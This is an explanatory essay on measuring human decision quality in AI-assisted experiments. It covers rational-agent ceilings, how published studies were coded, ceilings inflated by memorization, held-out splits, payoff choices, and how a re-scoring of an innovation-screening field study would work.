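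If participants have enough information, they can fall short of the ceiling for only a few reasons: they started with the wrong idea of how common each outcome is, misread the screen, revised their beliefs badly, or picked an action that didn't fit their beliefs. Misunderstanding the instructions can cause any of these. If participants lack the information, they may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers scored. A randomized experiment of this kind can still show that an AI raised accuracy, but not that people without the AI were deciding badly.

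An experiment can satisfy the rule and still be useless. In another of their examples, people look at election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election in which their vote doesn't count. Every choice is equally good if voting is free. If the researchers instead charge 25 cents for voting and explain the simulation, the best decision is never to vote, whatever the forecast.

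### Ten studies out of 39

Hullman, Kale and Hartline applied their rule to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, drawn at random from a survey of papers published at computing and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2021. They excluded seven as unsuitable, mostly because those studies asked for opinions, for example about fairness or music recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions.

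| Could participants have worked out the best decision? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Too little detail to tell | 4 |

Only 10 of the 39 studies (26 percent) therefore qualified in at least one condition. Even if all four unclear studies qualified fully, 28 studies would still have at least one condition that did not qualify.

Payoffs were a problem too. In 25 of the studies, researchers judged participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay, and 14 studies paid everyone the same amount whatever they answered. According to the coding table in the appendix, only four studies both gave all participants enough information and judged them by the rule that determined their pay. One of those four paid a flat amount, which counts as a clear rule even though it makes every answer equally good.

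Some of the coding is debatable. Two authors divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so probably only one person coded most studies. They classed Dressel and Farid's study of people predicting recidivism as unsuitable but included a later study of the same task, although both take the right answers from records. They also coded Lai and Tan's hotel-review study as using different rules for pay and for analysis, but Lai and Tan paid two cents per correct answer and reported the share of correct answers, and both rules reward the same choices. Recoding a few studies would not change the overall findings, but they only cover research up to 2021.

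Two of the re-scored experiments are in the sample. Bansal and colleagues' study qualified, though that seems generous for its LSAT task, where the AI's confidence figures were too high. Lai and Tan's study qualified in some conditions, presumably the ones in which people read how accurate the AI was.

### Possible is not the same as expected

Researchers can still calculate a ceiling with only the recorded data and a payoff, whatever instructions participants received. Most of the 39 studies would meet this weaker requirement if their data were available.

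Hullman, Kale and Hartline answer the fairness objection by saying that they use the ideal decision-maker as a fixed point for interpreting what people did, and don't expect people to behave like it. On this view, a ceiling shows what was possible with the information on the screen, and falling short of it doesn't mean that participants were at fault.

In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw only the AI's predictions scored 61.9 percent, and those who also read that the AI was about 87 percent accurate scored 74.6 percent. Anyone in the second group could have scored about 87 percent by believing the statement and copying every prediction, so their 12-point shortfall was a mistake under the experiment's own payoff. The first group fell 25 points short, but they had no way to know that the AI did better than guessing. The 87 percent standard is therefore a fair test of the second group's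 decisions but not of the first group's.

The ceiling is a fair standard for choosing a task or deciding whether an explanation is worth testing, because those decisions depend on what is possible, whatever the participants were told. But the re-scorings also use terms such as "over-reliance", which readers will take as criticism of the participants. A participant who doesn't know how reliable the AI is on each kind of case can over-rely in Guo and colleagues' sense while making sensible choices.

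It is especially hard to blame participants for discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases, because avoiding it requires knowing which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. Participants learn this slowly from feedback. After 50 product reviews with the right answers revealed, a careful participant could estimate the AI's overall accuracy of 84 percent with a standard error of about five points. But if one review in ten was of a kind the AI struggled with, the participant would have seen only about five of them.

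A fairer standard for judging people is the ideal decision-maker described by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who has only the examples and statistics that participants received and learns from feedback if they got any. Comparing its score with the usual ceiling would separate the payoff people lost because they lacked knowledge from the payoff they lost by using their knowledge badly. However, people also bring their own knowledge, for example about hotels or beer, which this decision-maker lacks. One solution is to record people's unaided answers and treat them as another signal, as the 2024 analysis does. But both that analysis and the 2025 one by Hullman and colleagues use a fully informed decision-maker.

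### A perfect score by memorizing

In a re-scoring, the ideal decision-maker's knowledge has to come from the experiment's own data. This causes trouble with texts and images, because nearly every one is unique. Here are eight invented hotel reviews:

| Review | Names a nearby street | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Genuine |
| B | Yes | Genuine |
| C | Yes | Genuine |
| D | Yes | Deceptive |
| E | No | Deceptive |
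| F | No | Deceptive |
| G | No | Deceptive |
| H | No | Genuine |

If the analyst treats each text as a separate signal, the data contain one outcome per signal. The text of review D always goes with "deceptive" and the text of review H always goes with "genuine", so the ideal decision-maker gets all eight reviews right, and would do so even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. If the analyst instead records only whether a review names a street, there are two signals with four reviews each. The best answer to each signal is right three times out of four, so the ceiling is 75 percent.

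Testing on new reviews shows which ceiling to believe. If the street rule holds in general and nothing else in the text matters, the rule will be right on 75 percent of new reviews. A decision-maker who has only memorized the eight old reviews will score 100 percent on those, but on a new review has to copy the answer from the old one that looks most similar. If the two reviews always match on the street, the copied answer will be right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), and the drop from 100 percent shows that the decision-maker was memorizing.

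Hullman and colleagues automate this check with a program. It randomly splits the data in two, learns from one part, and tries different numbers of groups, from 10 to 100 in their experiments with reviews. It rejects any grouping that scores more than one percentage point higher on the part it learned from than on the other, and keeps the best remaining one.

All three re-scorings in the main text of the 2024 paper used the inflated ceiling, as Guo and colleagues state in a footnote. They treat it as an upper limit on the true ceiling, and the stricter, grouped estimate from their appendix as a lower limit. Because their ideal decision-maker could only choose between two answers, memorizing pushed the inflated ceilings towards the hindsight figures given earlier (about 94 percent for hotel reviews and 81 percent for re-arrest) rather than 100 percent.

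An inflated ceiling doesn't always make people look worse. If R is the ceiling, R<sub>0</sub> the baseline and B the participants' score, their total loss as a share of the value of information is

(R − B) / (R − R<sub>0</sub>) = 1 + (R<sub>0</sub> − B) / (R − R<sub>0</sub>)

Raising R therefore moves the total loss towards 1 from either side. The inflated ceiling understated the loss for the hotel participants, who scored below the baseline, and overstated it for the LSAT participants, who scored above it. With a baseline of 65 and a score of 70, for example, the total loss is 0.74 if the ceiling is 84 but 0.5 if it is 75.

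As with the LSAT questions, the check on held-out data fails if the same case appears in both parts of the split. When 100 people each judge the same 50 reviews, randomly splitting the 5,000 answers will almost certainly put answers about every review in both parts. Hullman and colleagues also describe their split only as random.

The hotel-review results suggest that this may have happened in the 2025 analysis. The rounded figures point to a ceiling close to 100 percent, but Lai and Tan's model, trained on 1,280 reviews, got only 87 percent of new ones right. Sorting 320 reviews into groups by their wording is unlikely to do better than that on unseen reviews. Holding out whole reviews instead of individual rows would prevent the problem.

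Grouping can also make the ceiling too low. If something besides the street mattered, a reader who noticed it could beat 75 percent, so a grouped ceiling doesn't limit what people can score when they see the full text. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge this and say user studies should show participants the grouped cases too. They mention a composite made by superimposing similar images, but concede that even this wouldn't restore the limit. The AI's prediction and explanation would still come from the original images and could reveal something the composite had lost. For texts and images, it is safer to report a range, from the grouped estimate to the memorized one.

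### Whose payoff?

The ceiling also depends on the payoff, which the analyst chooses. Doctors, for example, may consider a missed diagnosis worse in some patients than in others. Changing the payoff can change which of two signals is more valuable.

Suppose half of 100 reviews are deceptive, and a website can delete or keep each one. Signal A sorts the reviews into two piles of 50, one with 40 deceptive reviews and one with 10. Signal B picks out 20 reviews that are all deceptive and leaves 80, of which 30 are deceptive. In the table, keeping a deceptive review loses one point.

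| Loss from deleting a genuine review | Value of signal A | Value of signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 30 | 20 |
| 9 points | 0 | 20 |

If the two errors are equally bad, signal A is better. If deleting a genuine review is nine times as bad as keeping a deceptive one, the website should delete a review only when the chance of deception is above 90 percent. Signal A is then useless, because only 80 percent of the reviews in even its more suspicious pile are deceptive.

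Hullman and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every possible threshold. Any payoff for a question with two possible truths is equivalent to a weighted mixture of threshold decisions. So if one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much for every decision that depends on that question. If each signal is worth more than the other at some thresholds, as with A and B, the ranking depends on the decision-maker's priorities.

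They also propose a single worst-case figure, the lowest value of information at any threshold from 0 to 100 percent. This figure is always zero under their formula. Someone who would delete a review on a one-in-a-million chance of deception must see almost no harm in deleting a genuine one, so even a perfect signal would bring them almost no benefit. The worst case is informative only if it is limited to thresholds that real decision-makers might have.

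Some decisions don't have a meaningful ceiling under any payoff. Hullman and colleagues give the example of investing in a start-up that might disrupt its industry, where past cases may not be a guide to the next one. Other decisions have more than one defensible answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyze data with an AI agent. At each of several choices between two defensible options, a coin toss determined which one the agent favoured, and participants followed the agent on 86 percent of the analytical choices. Neither option was wrong, so nobody can calculate how much payoff participants lost, but the experiment still shows how strongly the agent influenced them.

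### Few experiments, and the same authors

Even where a ceiling makes sense, researchers have tested the method on few experiments. The three main papers re-score five experiments published by other teams: Lai and Tan's, Bansal and colleagues', and the experiments on re-arrest, deepfakes and the four quick tasks. By comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments for their meta-analysis.

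Only the first two of those five included explanations. In the other three, people saw a percentage or an average of other people's answers. The re-scored evidence on explanations from other teams' experiments therefore comes from 320 hotel reviews, 20 exam questions and 100 product reviews.

Guo and colleagues didn't choose the three experiments they used in 2024 at random either. They describe the experiments as well regarded and thank the original researchers for providing the data. Teams that share their data may run better experiments than average. Authors introducing a method also have reason to pick examples in which it adds something, and Guo and colleagues report that theirs revealed overlooked sources of loss in all three experiments. A random selection might not have given such a consistent result.

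Ziyang Guo and Jessica Hullman co-wrote all three main papers, so any mistake in their general approach could affect every re-scoring. But Guo and colleagues posted their code and the original data for the 2024 paper online, which lets other researchers repeat the calculations with different choices, such as holding out whole exam questions.

### What a re-scoring of a newer study would need

A field experiment with an AI that writes explanations in ordinary prose makes a good test case. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to a UMass seminar announcement, *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations?*,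 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners, and the proposals were for a 2024 challenge on global health equity. The researchers ran the experiment with MIT Solve, a marketplace for social innovations.

Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI help outperformed the group without it. The rationales made people more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. In an August 2026 summary, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology company Okoone instead reports that adding the rationale removed the improvement. Okoone also reports that a panel of four human experts set the standard for a correct decision.

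A re-scorer could treat the panel's verdict as the true state. The ceiling would then measure how well someone could predict the opinion of four experts, rather than how well they could pick proposals that will succeed. The experts could also split two against two, so the re-scorer would need to know how the researchers handled ties. Some screening criteria were subjective, and a ceiling for those would mean little unless the experts mostly agreed.

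According to Okoone, evaluators working alone agreed with the AI's recommendation 54 percent of the time, and those in both AI groups agreed with it about 75 percent of the time. If seeing the recommendation never drove anyone away from it, evaluators followed the AI in roughly 21 of every 46 cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, or slightly under half. To judge whether that was too often, a re-scorer would need to know how often the AI and unaided evaluators each matched the panel on the proposals where they disagreed with each other.

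Under Hullman, Kale and Hartline's rule, calling the evaluators biased would also require that they knew the panel's verdict was the standard and had enough information to estimate the chance that a proposal met it. The share of proposals that passed and the AI's record of matching the panel would both help them make that estimate. Without this information, someone who rejected a proposal the panel liked may simply have had higher standards.

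The payoff would matter a great deal because the rationales changed which mistakes people made. Okoone reports that evaluators with rationales passed fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected and rejected more that it would have passed. The error counts in this table are invented but follow that pattern.

| Per 100 proposals | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals passed | 12 | 6 |
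| Strong proposals rejected | 10 | 17 |
| Total cost if the errors are equally bad | 22 | 23 |
| Total cost if rejecting a strong proposal is three times as bad | 42 | 57 |
| Total cost if passing a weak proposal is three times as bad | 46 | 35 |

The two designs perform almost equally well when both types of error are weighted equally, but either can be clearly better depending on which error matters more. An organization looking for unusual ideas would probably worry most about rejecting strong proposals. By that standard, the rationales did harm that a count of correct decisions would barely show.

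The small number of proposals would be the biggest obstacle. The 3,002 decisions cover only 48 proposals, or about 63 decisions each. If the re-scorer held out half of the proposals, each held-out proposal would count for about four percentage points, and an estimate of 75 percent accuracy would have a standard error of about nine points. That is too imprecise to show what an ideal reader of the proposals could achieve. A decision-maker who saw only the AI's recommendation and one evaluator's unaided answer would be easier to score, because these have four possible combinations, but that estimate would also depend on only 48 proposals.

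To separate reliance loss from discrimination loss, the re-scorer would also need to know what people in the AI groups would have decided alone. If they did not answer before seeing the recommendation, the re-scorer would have to estimate what they would have answered from the group without AI, as Guo and colleagues did for the hotel reviews.

The rationale should not help an ideal decision-maker who already has the proposal and the recommendation, as long as the AI wrote it from those alone. But if the language model's training data included information about an applicant, the rationale could contain new information. The re-scorer could look for rationales that mention facts missing from the proposals.
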